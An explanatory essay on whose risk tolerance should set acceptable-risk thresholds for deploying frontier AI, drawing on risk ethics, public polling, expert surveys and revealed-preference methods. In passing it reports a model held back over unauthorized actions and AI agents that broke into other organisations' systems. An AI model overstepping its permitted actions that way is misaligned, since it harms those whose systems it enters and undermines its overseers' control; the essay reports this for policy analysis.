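# Whose risk tolerance should set the acceptable-risk threshold for deploying AI

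## What is an acceptable-risk threshold, and what does risk tolerance mean?

An acceptable-risk threshold is the level of estimated risk above which a developer may not deploy a system without further safeguards. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation have used such limits for decades, and companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, now publish their own. Every threshold depends on risk tolerance, a judgement about how much risk is worth taking. People differ in that judgement, and a widely deployed AI system exposes many of them to the same risk at once.

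In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model was less likely to give up on tasks than before, and OpenAI had to weigh that gain against the model's unauthorized actions. OpenAI both set the bar and judged whether the model met it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed the delay but said such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, also quoted there, saw a real risk to public safety in agents that overstep their boundaries, but added that the information released so far did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

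Because no probability has been published, this example uses invented figures. Suppose that an agent that works in people's email and files has a 0.3% chance per year of causing a serious leak of personal records. The developer, which earns money from the release, would accept up to 1%. The users, who save hours of work each week, would accept 0.5%. Third parties, who are exposed to the risk but did not choose to use the system, would accept 0.1%. They include the tenants of a landlord who runs the agent on a full inbox. The developer makes one release decision that affects everyone exposed. If it releases the agent, the tenants carry three times the risk they would accept, but if it holds the agent back, the users lose a product whose risk they would accept. Opening access in stages, or only to vetted customers, helps when users differ in their risk tolerance, but it does little for a tenant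 whose landlord is a vetted customer.

The percentages in this example are risk tolerances. A risk tolerance is the highest level of a given risk that a person or group will accept for a given benefit. People have risk tolerances, whereas a threshold is a rule that somebody adopts. Not everyone uses the terms this way. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists "risk tolerances" among the other names for thresholds. Treating the two as the same makes it easy to overlook whose tolerance a given rule reflects.

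*A Three-Party Model Tool for Ethical Risk Analysis* (Hermansson and Hansson, 2007) divides the parties to a risk decision into those exposed to the risk, those who benefit and those who decide. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) notes that one person can hold several of these roles, and that some combinations are ethically problematic. The developer of the email agent decides and benefits. The users benefit and are exposed, but they can at least decide whether to sign up, while the tenants are exposed and have no say.

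### Probability, severity and the number of people harmed

For setting thresholds, risk means the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Risk* (2007, revised 2022) lists five common senses of the word, including the unwanted event itself and its probability alone. In many disciplines, the standard technical sense is the product of probability and severity, such as the expected number of deaths. This usage entered risk analysis with an influential reactor safety study in 1975.

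Multiplying probability by severity gives a convenient single number, but it leaves out things people care about. The encyclopedia entry compares a 1-in-1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1-in-100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected deaths are 0.001 and 0.0005, so anyone who minimizes expected deaths must prefer the second, but someone who especially wants to avoid large disasters may reasonably prefer the first. The entry also compares exposing one person to a 90% chance of being killed with exposing a hundred people to a 1% chance each. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1, so minimizing expected deaths favours concentrating the risk on one person.

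Regulators in many industries set two limits, as Koessler and colleagues report. One applies to individual risk, the yearly chance that one exposed person dies or suffers harm. The other applies to societal risk, the yearly chance of a single event that harms many people at once. For AI the difference could be very large. Suppose two AI systems each expose 100 million people to a one-in-a-million chance of death per year, which makes 100 expected deaths a year. The first system causes about 100 separate fatal accidents a year. The second has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing one event that kills a million people. A limit on individual risk alone would allow both systems or neither, because the risk to each person is the same.

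### Limits on risk and limits on capability

A threshold stated directly as risk gives a likelihood and a severity. In a template from Koessler and colleagues, the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. Whoever sets those numbers must also decide what kinds of harm count, over what period and in what territory, how direct the causal link must be, and what baseline the increase is measured from.

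A capability threshold is a limit defined by what a model can do, and developers use it in place of a direct estimate of risk. They can test whether a model helps a novice through the steps of a cyberattack far more easily than they can estimate how many attacks will follow. Frontier developers still usually rely on capability thresholds, according to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that these thresholds still imply a risk tolerance, whether or not the company has written one down.

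Koessler and colleagues describe two ways to use a risk threshold. In direct use, the developer estimates the risk of a release and, if the estimate exceeds the threshold, adds safeguards and repeats the process. This is the more common of the two in other industries. For instance, US aviation guidance caps the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight-hour.

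To use a risk threshold indirectly, the developer or regulator first sets the threshold, then builds a risk model, which maps the pathways from a capability to a harm. They use the model to find the capability level at which risk would cross the threshold, and that level becomes the capability threshold.

To illustrate the procedure with invented numbers, suppose the risk threshold is a 0.1 percentage point increase in the annual chance of a successful attack on a power grid. Suppose also that there is one attempt a year, with a 1% chance of success without AI. A model that can explain known software flaws raises that chance to 1.05%, an increase of 0.05 points, and passes. A model that can plan a whole attack for an unskilled group raises it to 1.5%, an increase of 0.5 points, and fails. The capability threshold therefore belongs somewhere between these two levels of capability. But if attempts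 rise to three a year, the weaker model adds about 0.15 points and exceeds the risk threshold, even though its capability test results have not changed.

That sensitivity to outside conditions is the main weakness of capability thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues observe that these thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often neglect context such as the threat landscape. Direct risk estimates have little data from past incidents to draw on, and a company that must stay under a numerical limit has a reason to produce a low estimate. But a limit fixed in advance makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. Koessler and colleagues conclude that developers should define risk thresholds and use them to help set capability thresholds, but rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. Until risk estimates improve, they say, risk thresholds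 should inform decisions without determining them. They also consider regulators the more legitimate body to define risk thresholds, since much of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

This division of labour seems sensible, though it depends heavily on the risk model. Experts convened by the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute at the AI Action Summit raised the difficulty of translating between the two kinds of threshold, according to an OECD blog post also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They also noted that thresholds involve many value judgements, and that a bias towards quantification can conceal this when the threshold is a probability.

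The choice of baseline is a technical detail that can conceal a value judgement. Many developers measure marginal risk, which is the increase over a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that this baseline varies and may be human performance, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. If each release may add 0.1 points of risk over the previous one, ten releases can all follow the rule and together add a full point, which is more than someone willing to tolerate 0.1 points in total has agreed to.

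### Belief, attitude and expected benefit

Suppose a survey asks whether a company should release a model, and a respondent says no. The answer could reflect a risk belief, which is how probable or severe they think the harm is. It could also reflect a risk attitude, which is the weight they give to bad outcomes relative to good ones when nobody disputes the probabilities. Or they may expect little benefit.

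The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes pessimism from cautiousness. A pessimist assigns bad outcomes a higher probability than is most plausible, while a cautious person may have the odds right and still give up some expected value to avoid the worst outcomes. In its example, a lottery ticket has a 50% chance of paying €100, so the average payout is €50. A person who values the ticket at only €30 is risk-averse. The €20 gap comes from their attitude to risk, since the odds are not in question.

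Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, put all three elements into one equation for how much a person likes a risky option X:

Preference(X) = a × expected benefit(X) + b × perceived risk(X) + c

The coefficient b is the attitude towards risk as the person perceives it, and it is negative for someone who dislikes risk.

Two hypothetical people, Ana and Ben, are each deciding whether to accept a coding agent and a medical adviser. They expect 10 units of benefit from each system and think a serious failure would do 1,000 units of harm. Perceived risk is the believed probability of failure times that harm. Both give perceived risk twice the weight of benefit, so a = 1, b = −2 and c = 0. Ana thinks the coding agent has a 0.8% chance of failing seriously and the medical adviser 0.2%. Ben believes the reverse. Ana's score is 10 − 2 × 8 = −6 for the coding agent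 and 10 − 2 × 2 = 6 for the medical adviser, so she rejects the coding agent and accepts the medical adviser. Ben does the opposite. Yet they have the same attitude, and even the same tolerance. Each would accept any probability of serious failure up to 0.5%, where twice the expected harm equals the benefit.

Two more people, Carla and Dev, share Ana's belief about the coding agent and accept it anyway, for different reasons.

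| Person | Believed probability of harm | Weight on expected harm | Expected benefit | Score | Verdict on the coding agent | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8% | 2 | 10 | −6 | rejects | 0.5% |
| Ben | 0.2% | 2 | 10 | 6 | accepts | 0.5% |
| Carla | 0.8% | 1 | 10 | 2 | accepts | 1% |
| Dev | 0.8% | 2 | 20 | 4 | accepts | 1% |

Evidence could settle the dispute between Ana and Ben, because both would accept the agent if they believed good tests that put the probability of harm at 0.3%. No safety test would remove the difference in tolerance between Ana and Carla, who weigh the same harm differently. The distinction also matters when inferring a threshold from people's verdicts. A regulator who relied on the 0.3% estimate and knew only that Ana rejected the agent would infer that her tolerance was below 0.3%, when it is actually 0.5%. The resulting limit would be too strict,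 because Ana rejected the agent only because her own estimate of the probability was higher.

In studies by Weber and colleagues, one of them with 560 participants, undergraduates at Ohio State University rated how likely they were to do things such as bungee jumping or cheating on an exam, and how risky and beneficial these seemed. Their willingness differed mainly because they perceived the risks and benefits differently. Their attitudes towards perceived risk varied much less, and most were mildly or clearly averse to it. The article by Weber and colleagues also cites research in which entrepreneurs differed from other managers in being overly optimistic about risks, not in liking risk more. If AI developers resemble these entrepreneurs, a company could share the public's risk tolerance and still release systems that the public would reject.

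The result may not apply directly to AI. The students had a median age of 18, the data are correlational, and the activities were mostly ones people choose for themselves, unlike the risk the tenant faces. Beliefs about risk are also hard to separate from expected benefits. People who see more risk in an activity tend to expect less benefit from it, apparently because a general feeling about the activity influences both judgements. Surveys can at least use separate questions. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), which presented respondents with a scenario of generative AI in legal disputes, measured the severity, magnitude and plausibility of the risk separately from its acceptance. On a five-point scale, respondents rated severity 3.02 on average and plausibility 3.68.

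### Whose tolerance: three candidate standards

The median standard sets the limit at the risk tolerance of the person in the middle of the distribution. The most-averse standard sets it at the tolerance of the most risk-averse person or group, sometimes counting only those whose attitudes are reasonable. A revealed-preference standard sets it at the risk people seem to accept, judging by what they do, buy or put up with.

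Each standard must specify whose tolerance counts, and customers are not the only people exposed. Suppose that 30 of every 100 people exposed to the email agent are users, who tolerate a 0.5% risk, and 70 are third parties, who tolerate 0.1%. At the agent's estimated risk of 0.3%, the median user would accept deployment but the median exposed person would not. Revealed preference has the same problem, since a user's subscription is some evidence of the user's tolerance but not of the tenant's. Staying in the flat may not show that the tenant accepts the risk either, because the tenant may not know that the agent exists.

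Requiring consent from everyone exposed would answer that worry, but it is the extreme form of the most-averse standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if actual consent were required, any resident could forbid everyone else to drive in town. It is also hard to choose a cut-off for exempting small risks. The philosopher Robert Nozick observed that a tradition which counts the theft of a penny as a violation of rights has no obvious place for a minimum probability of harm. The encyclopedia entry suggests that exposure can be acceptable without individual consent if it belongs to an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but all of them get to drive. For the tenant, then, acceptability would depend not only on the 0.3% but also on what the tenant gains from living among people who use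 such agents, and whether that gain is a fair return for the exposure.

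## How much do people differ in the AI risk they accept?

The median standard requires an estimate of people's median risk tolerance, and the most-averse standard requires estimates for the least tolerant people. Pollsters asked the public many questions about AI in 2026, but hardly any about risk tolerance. Most asked whether AI is moving too fast or whether people worry about it, and the answers combine how risky people think AI is, how they feel about taking risks, and how much benefit they expect. Only one survey, of 933 Australians, seems to come close to asking what chance of an AI catastrophe people would accept.

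### American polls on the pace of AI

In five national US polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop (Hendrix 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). The polls' margins of error range from 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points.

| Poll, 2026 | Sample | Answer counted | All | Democrats | Republicans |
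|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist/YouGov, October 2–5 | 1,381 registered voters | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 59% |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Quinnipiac, September 24–27 | 1,202 adults | Companies should stop or slow down until safety can be evaluated | 77% | not published | not published |
| CBS News/YouGov, September 16–18 | 2,051 adults | Companies should stop or slow down | 55% | 68% | 41% |
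| Fox News, January 23–26 | 1,005 registered voters | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% | 64% | 54% |

The Quinnipiac and CBS News polls took place about a week apart, and their results differ by 22 points. Wording probably explains much of the gap. Quinnipiac's options for stopping and slowing both included the phrase "until their safety can be evaluated", which gives a reason for the delay and implies that it will end. CBS News asked only about the speed of research and development. In the Quinnipiac poll 30% wanted companies to stop, compared with 12% in the CBS News poll. The 22-point gap is about as large as the one between Democrats and Republicans in the AP-NORC poll, so these percentages should be read as partly a result of question wording, not purely as a measure of risk tolerance.

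Some of the opinions are also less firm than the table suggests. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found in a February survey that 63% of US adults said AI was advancing too quickly and 16% were not sure. In the Fox News poll a month earlier, only 1% said they didn't know. Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) reported on a September poll of 1,502 registered voters for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed. Half said AI was moving too fast, but the voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about.

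Party differences have grown quickly. In a poll around the start of June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points. By October the gap in the Economist/YouGov poll was 23 points. In between, AI agents run by several companies had broken into other organisations' systems, President Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown, and Democrats had taken up the issue in the midterm campaign. It seems more likely that partisans revised their beliefs about AI or adopted their party's position than that, within four months, Democrats became less willing to bear a given risk for a given benefit and Republicans became more willing. The parties still agree on the goal of safety. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reported that similar shares of both called keeping AI under human control an extremely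 or very important priority for government.

The evidence on age is mixed. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that people under 30 expressed more concern than people aged 60 or older in the AP-NORC poll. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), 53% of adults under 30 gave a negative assessment of AI in February and March, compared with 32% of those 65 and over. But in YouGov's June poll, 28% of adults under 45 were content with the pace of AI, compared with 18% of older adults. The age bands and questions differ, so these results don't strictly contradict each other, but a regulator couldn't use them to rank age groups reliably by caution. People more familiar with AI tend to have a better opinion of it, but even among Annenberg's heavy users, 34% were negative and 23% positive.

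### What happens when caution has a price

A large majority of US adults support safety requirements for AI when pollsters ask about safety on its own. In September, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reported that in the same poll 81% said safety should come before innovation and 69% agreed that it was important to stay ahead of China, so at least half of the respondents must have endorsed both goals. The poll did not measure which goal they would give up if they had to choose.

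Other pollsters made respondents choose between caution and speed. Fox News found that 8 in 10 voters favoured careful development of AI to manage its risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Public First, polling for Politico in September 2026, described the downside of caution more bluntly. According to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), 43% would accept the US falling behind other countries if safer systems required it, and 37% would take the risk so that the US could lead. The margin for caution was about 60 points in the first poll and 6 in the second. The polls differ in more than their wording, so the gap may have other causes, but it fits the definition of risk tolerance as relative to a benefit. People who seem very cautious may accept a good deal of risk once they see what they would give up by being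 cautious.

Of the questions in these US polls, the Public First one comes closest to measuring risk tolerance, because it asks respondents to weigh a risk against a benefit. But it doesn't specify a probability, and respondents clearly had very different ones in mind. In the same poll, 17% thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, 46% saw a large or moderate risk, 15% a small one and 7% none. So someone who refused the gamble might have been refusing a 90% chance of disaster or a 1% chance.

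### Experts and the public

The fullest comparison of experts with the public is *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 396 registered US voters and 118 AI experts who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. In October 2023, both groups used sliders to rate 18 scenarios that might occur within a decade or two, from loss of privacy to human extinction. They rated each scenario's likelihood from 0% to 100% and its impact from "negligible" to "catastrophic".

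Voters rated both the likelihood and the impact of AI risks higher than experts did, and the gap was wider for impact. The estimated gap was 0.306 for likelihood and 0.649 for impact. If these coefficients are on the log-odds scale, as is usual for this kind of model, voters would average about 58 for likelihood and 66 for impact where experts averaged 50 on a slider. The two groups largely agreed on how the risks compare with one another. Both thought existential disasters were much less likely than economic or ethical harms, but more serious. Voters were also more in favor of slowing AI down, while experts more often wanted to maintain or accelerate the pace.

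These are measures of people's beliefs about risk and the policy they prefer, and the difference in beliefs alone could explain why voters wanted a slower pace. Gruetzemacher and colleagues leave open whether the experts were complacent or the voters alarmist. The expert sample is also weak. The researchers emailed 8,000 people and 120 (1.5%) agreed to take part, so those with strong views on AI risk may be overrepresented.

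Experts disagree among themselves at least as much. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A mean three times the median indicates that a minority gave very high figures. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has put it at effectively zero. That paper's own survey found that many AI experts had little exposure to the central concepts of AI safety.

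Estimates are higher for less extreme disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected judgements from 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more if current trends continue. Either more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion counted as catastrophic. Few people would tolerate the same probability for each, so a survey of risk tolerance has to specify the kind of catastrophe.

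Ratings of "risk" are even harder to use when the survey doesn't define the word. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 1,100 people in Germany rated possible developments over the next ten years on scales from −100% to +100%. They gave "destroys humanity" a risk score of 42%, but gave AI that administers justice 65% and AI that supervises private life 67%. They almost certainly didn't think an AI judge would be worse than the end of humanity, so some probably gave extinction a lower score because they thought it unlikely. If so, their scores mix probability with severity. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares similar ratings from experts and the public. People weigh perceived risk and benefit when deciding what to accept, but a regulator can't use these ratings to infer the highest probability of harm a person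 would tolerate.

### Comparisons between countries

A model available worldwide puts people at risk in countries with different attitudes to AI. Existing polls don't reliably show how much those attitudes differ. In the Public First poll, 78% of Americans saw at least some risk that AI would destroy humanity. Roy Morgan surveyed 1,413 Australians by text message in October 2025, and about one in four saw a risk of human extinction. Australians may be less worried, but the American question offered several degrees of risk, which gave people with slight doubts an answer to choose. The American poll also took place eleven months later, in the same week as a public debate in which two Anthropic employees put the chance of AI destroying humanity within ten years at 10%.

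Asking identical questions in every country would remove the problem of wording. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a questionnaire designed for this, with a blank for the name of the respondent's country. Answers on its seven-point scale, from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk", can rank countries by how worried their people are. But the scale doesn't measure what chance of a given harm people would accept, such as whether it would be 0.1% in a worried country and 1% in a relaxed one. A threshold that applies across borders depends on those probabilities.

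### The "white male effect"

In a survey about hazards other than AI, white men gave lower risk ratings on average than white women, non-white men or non-white women. James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz analysed the survey in *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (1994). It asked about 1,500 Americans to rate hazards such as nuclear waste and chemical pollution. Most of the difference came from about 30% of the white men, who rated the hazards very low, while the other white men gave ratings similar to everybody else's. The low raters tended to have more education and higher incomes, to be politically conservative and to trust the institutions that manage technology. They were also more willing to let society impose very small risks on people without their consent, so they differed in which risks they found acceptable as well as in how dangerous they thought the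 hazards were.

A biological difference between the sexes is an unlikely explanation, since non-white men and women gave similar ratings. One explanation is that well-placed white men see less danger because they have more control over technologies, gain more from them and are less exposed when something goes wrong. *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (Dan Kahan, Donald Braman and colleagues, 2007) argues instead that people dismiss risks when admitting them would threaten activities on which their group's standing depends, and that white men with hierarchical and individualistic values dismiss the risks of industry and guns for this reason.

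If people give low risk ratings because they face little exposure and benefit a lot, their ratings may be accurate for them, but a limit based on those ratings would shift risk onto everyone else. If they give low ratings to protect an identity, the ratings should follow political conflict, and other groups' ratings could do the same once AI becomes a partisan issue. The party gap in YouGov's polls widened between June and October, which fits the identity explanation, though supporters of each party may simply have heard different facts.

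AI surveys show only traces of the pattern. In the Fox News poll, women were more likely than men to support a slower pace, and mothers more likely than fathers. But figures for men as a whole can't show whether the effect holds for AI, because the original effect came from a minority of white men. Testing for it would require ratings broken down by race and sex together, and the spread of ratings within each group.

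That minority, thirty percent of white men, is roughly one American adult in ten. A group that small can lower the average risk rating but will barely move the median, which matters for the choice of standard. It could have far more influence if the people who decide on deployment came disproportionately from it. Of the 118 experts in the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 99 were men, compared with about half of the voters. Part of the gap between experts and voters may therefore reflect a difference between men and women.

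### What chance of catastrophe would people accept?

Some evidence suggests that people's opinions on AI depend on their attitude to risk as well as their beliefs. *Support for AI Development* (2024) reports a survey in which respondents rated their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and said how far they agreed with further development of AI. Each extra point of willingness was associated with about 0.2 points more support, so the most and least risk-averse respondents differed by about two points on the agreement scale. The correlation may overstate the role of attitude, since people who like taking risks may also expect more benefit or less harm from AI. A person's general willingness to take risks also doesn't establish what probability of a particular outcome they would accept.

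Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that half of the 933 respondents to the Australian survey would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. A measure of risk tolerance needs to specify a probability, a harm and a benefit, and this question specifies all three. The benefit is far larger than anyone could promise from a single model release, so tolerance for an ordinary release should be lower. Noetel also cites expert forecasts of catastrophic AI risk by 2100 that range from 2% to 12%, and even the lowest is twice the risk that half of the respondents refused.

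An even split over whether to accept a 1% risk of catastrophe leaves the median tolerance very uncertain. If 51 people in 100 refuse that risk and would refuse any chance of catastrophe, however small, the median is zero. If 49 refuse and the other 51 would each accept up to 5%, the median is 5%. These two populations would look almost the same in a survey that asked only about 1%. To find the median, researchers would have to ask about a range of probabilities, perhaps from 0.001% to 10%. They would also need the lower part of that range to apply the most-averse standard, because people who refuse 1% may differ widely in what they would accept.

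Eighty percent of respondents would also support postponing advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. For the 80%, having advanced AI ten years sooner is not worth an additional 4.5 percentage points of risk. They may not accept the remaining 0.5% either, because someone who would tolerate no risk at all would still prefer the delay.

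A third result from the same survey suggests a much stricter limit. In it, 94% of respondents expected AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation, where Noetel puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight. A 1% risk is 300,000 times as large. If the half who didn't refuse the 1% risk would accept it, at least 44% of the sample both wanted airline-level safety and would take a 1% chance of catastrophe for large enough benefits. These views can be consistent, since people may expect everyday products to be as safe as aeroplanes and still consider a single gamble with enormous stakes. Risk per flight and risk of a catastrophe by the end of the century are also different quantities, so a regulator would have to convert one into the other before using the airline standard as a limit.

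It's also unclear how well people can tell small probabilities apart. A respondent who refuses a 1% risk might have refused 0.01% just as firmly because they were reacting to the word "catastrophe". Researchers could test this by randomly assigning respondents different figures. If acceptance hardly changed between 0.01% and 1%, the answers would reflect opposition to any gamble with catastrophe, and researchers couldn't derive a numerical threshold from them.

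Economists have tried to calculate a tolerable probability without a survey. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a model to work out the highest chance of extinction that a benevolent social planner would accept in return for faster economic growth. This avoids the difficulty people have with small numbers. But the planner's aversion to risk is an assumption of the model, and researchers would have to measure people's actual aversion to risk to base a standard on the public's tolerance.

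## Does people's behaviour show what risk they accept?

A survey respondent can demand airline-level safety from AI without giving anything up. Economists call such answers cheap talk. The revealed-preference standard relies instead on choices in which people do give something up, such as wages when they turn down a dangerous job or money when they buy a safer car. Polls on AI seem to support the concern about cheap talk, since the majority for caution was much smaller in the poll that stated the downside of caution more bluntly.

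### Starr's accident statistics

The standard goes back to Chauncey Starr's *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969). Starr, an engineer at UCLA, assumed that societies learn by trial and error how many accidental deaths to accept in return for a technology's benefits. If so, accident records show what people accept, and a regulator can use them to set limits for new technologies. Starr counted about four deaths a year for each large conventional power station and used that figure to judge nuclear plants. Regulators of other hazards also use everyday risks as benchmarks.

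Starr measured risk as deaths per hour of exposure. He measured the benefit of voluntary activities, such as skiing, by what the average participant spent on them, and the benefit of involuntary ones by their contribution to a person's income. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) explains how he did this for electric power. He considered how far national output per head would fall without electricity, assumed that electricity accounted for 35% of US energy use, and estimated the benefit at about $1,000 per person per year.

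When Starr plotted risk against benefit, acceptable risk seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so people would bear eight times the risk for twice the benefit. For the same benefit, people also seemed to accept about a thousand times as much risk from activities they chose as from those imposed on them.

That ratio would weaken the case of an AI company that cited its users as proof of public acceptance. In the example of the email agent, users accepted a 0.5% yearly chance of a serious leak. If Starr's ratio held for leaks as well as deaths, third parties who got the same benefit would accept only 0.0005%. The agent's estimated risk of 0.3% would be 600 times what they would accept.

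However, the ratio depends heavily on how the data are analysed. Otway and Cohen fitted new curves to Starr's data and found that voluntary risk rose with the benefit to the power of 1.8, and involuntary risk with roughly the sixth power. They left natural hazards out of the involuntary curve because Starr had assigned them no benefit, which left only three data points. With these exponents, the ratio of voluntary to involuntary risk shrinks about eighteenfold each time the benefit doubles, and at some level of benefit the curves cross. The benefit estimates are also uncertain. Otway and Cohen estimated the benefit of electricity from the utilities' share of national output and got about $100 per person, a tenth of Starr's figure. They agreed that personal control matters to people, but considered any numerical ratio speculative.

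The other problem they raised would remain even with a larger sample of activities. Accident records show actual deaths, but people act on the risk they perceive, often with poor information. In the statistics, someone who accepts a hazard because they underestimate it looks the same as someone with a high risk tolerance. Starr himself recognised that authorities or dogma could influence the public's acceptance of involuntary risks.

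### What people said about the risks they lived with

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested Starr's assumption in 1978 by asking 76 people, recruited through the League of Women Voters in Oregon, whether they found current risks acceptable. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in 2013 and describe both studies in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016).

Participants considered 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. One group rated each item's risk of death, and the other rated its benefit to society. Both groups gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion. Everyone then judged whether each item's current risk was too high, acceptable, or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change. The instructions defined a risk as acceptable when extra safety would not be worth its cost. The acceptable level was the perceived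 risk divided by the factor. In the 2013 study, for instance, the people who rated risk gave motor vehicles a score of 50 and on average wanted them to be 7.9 times safer, so the acceptable level was 50 ÷ 7.9, or about 6.3.

| Judgement of the current risk | 1978 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Should be safer | 50% | 25.8% |
| Acceptable | 40% | 66.4% |
| Could be riskier | 10% | 7.7% |

A regulator who treated existing risks as acceptable would have disagreed with 60% of the 1978 judgements, usually by allowing more risk than the respondents considered acceptable. If society had already settled on acceptable levels of risk, most of the judgements should have fallen in the middle row. The respondents did accept somewhat more risk from activities they considered more beneficial, as Starr would have expected. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*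 that people in other surveys also considered most current risks too high. They add that acceptance seems to depend on familiarity, control, equity and the potential for catastrophe, as well as on whether the risk is voluntary.

The 2013 results support Starr's view more. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that fewer people wanted more safety because many of the 30 risks had fallen since 1978, which would fit the idea that societies correct their mistakes. But the 75 participants in 2013 came from an online labour market, so the two samples aren't directly comparable. Even if societies do correct their mistakes, doing so took decades for cars and pesticides. Frontier AI changes within months, so its current level of risk can hardly be the result of long adjustment.

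The 2013 ratings also complicate Starr's division of activities into voluntary and involuntary. On a scale from 1 (voluntary) to 7 (involuntary), skiing scored 1.6 and nuclear power 5.1. Motor vehicles, which Starr had placed on the involuntary curve, scored 3.0. Many people drive because they have no other way to get to work, and an employee whose company requires an AI assistant is in a similar position.

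A defender of revealed preferences can reply that the respondents, though told to consider costs, didn't have to pay for the safety they asked for. In *On Markets for Risk*, Sagoff contrasts the trouble people take to make buses safe with their failure to wear seat belts in their own cars. Bus passengers don't pay separately for each precaution, and *Risk within Reason* warns that extravagance is likely when the people at risk don't share the cost of reducing it. On this view, people's failure to wear seat belts is a better guide to their risk tolerance than the trouble they take over bus safety.

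But Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein give another explanation for the seat belt in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*. They argue that the chance of death on any one trip may be too small to concern a driver, who then never thinks about the risk of all trips together. People also use AI one session at a time. If each session had a one-in-a-million chance of leaking something serious, the chance of at least one leak over ten years of ten sessions a day would be about 3.6%. A person might ignore the risk of each session and still refuse the 3.6% risk if it were presented as a single decision.

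### The value of a statistical life

Economists have a more precise way to infer tolerance from behaviour. They compare pay in safer and more dangerous jobs, try to allow for other differences between the jobs, and treat the remaining difference in pay as the price of the risk. The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life* summarises labour-market studies, most prominently by the economist W. Kip Viscusi, in which American workers who face an additional 1-in-100,000 yearly risk of a fatal accident earn about $61 a year more. The value of a statistical life is the extra pay divided by the extra risk:

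$61 ÷ (1/100,000) = $6.1 million

Among 100,000 such workers, one more would die each year on average, and together they would receive $6.1 million for bearing the risk, but none of them has agreed to die for that sum. The figure is the rate at which workers accept money for small risks, and it is weak evidence of what anyone would want in return for a large one.

US agencies use this exchange rate to decide which safety rules are worth their cost. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* starts from the observation that safety is a significant factor in private decisions such as choosing a job or a product. The department now uses $14.2 million per death prevented for analyses with a base year of 2025, so removing a 1-in-100,000 risk of death is worth $142 per person.

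The same rate can produce a risk threshold if the calculation runs the other way:

highest acceptable risk of death = benefit ÷ value of a statistical life

An AI product worth $500 a year to its user could therefore carry a yearly risk of death of up to $500 ÷ $14.2 million, or about 3.5 in 100,000. This is the most attractive form of the revealed-preference standard because it gives a numerical limit that rises with the benefit and is based on decisions in which people had something to lose.

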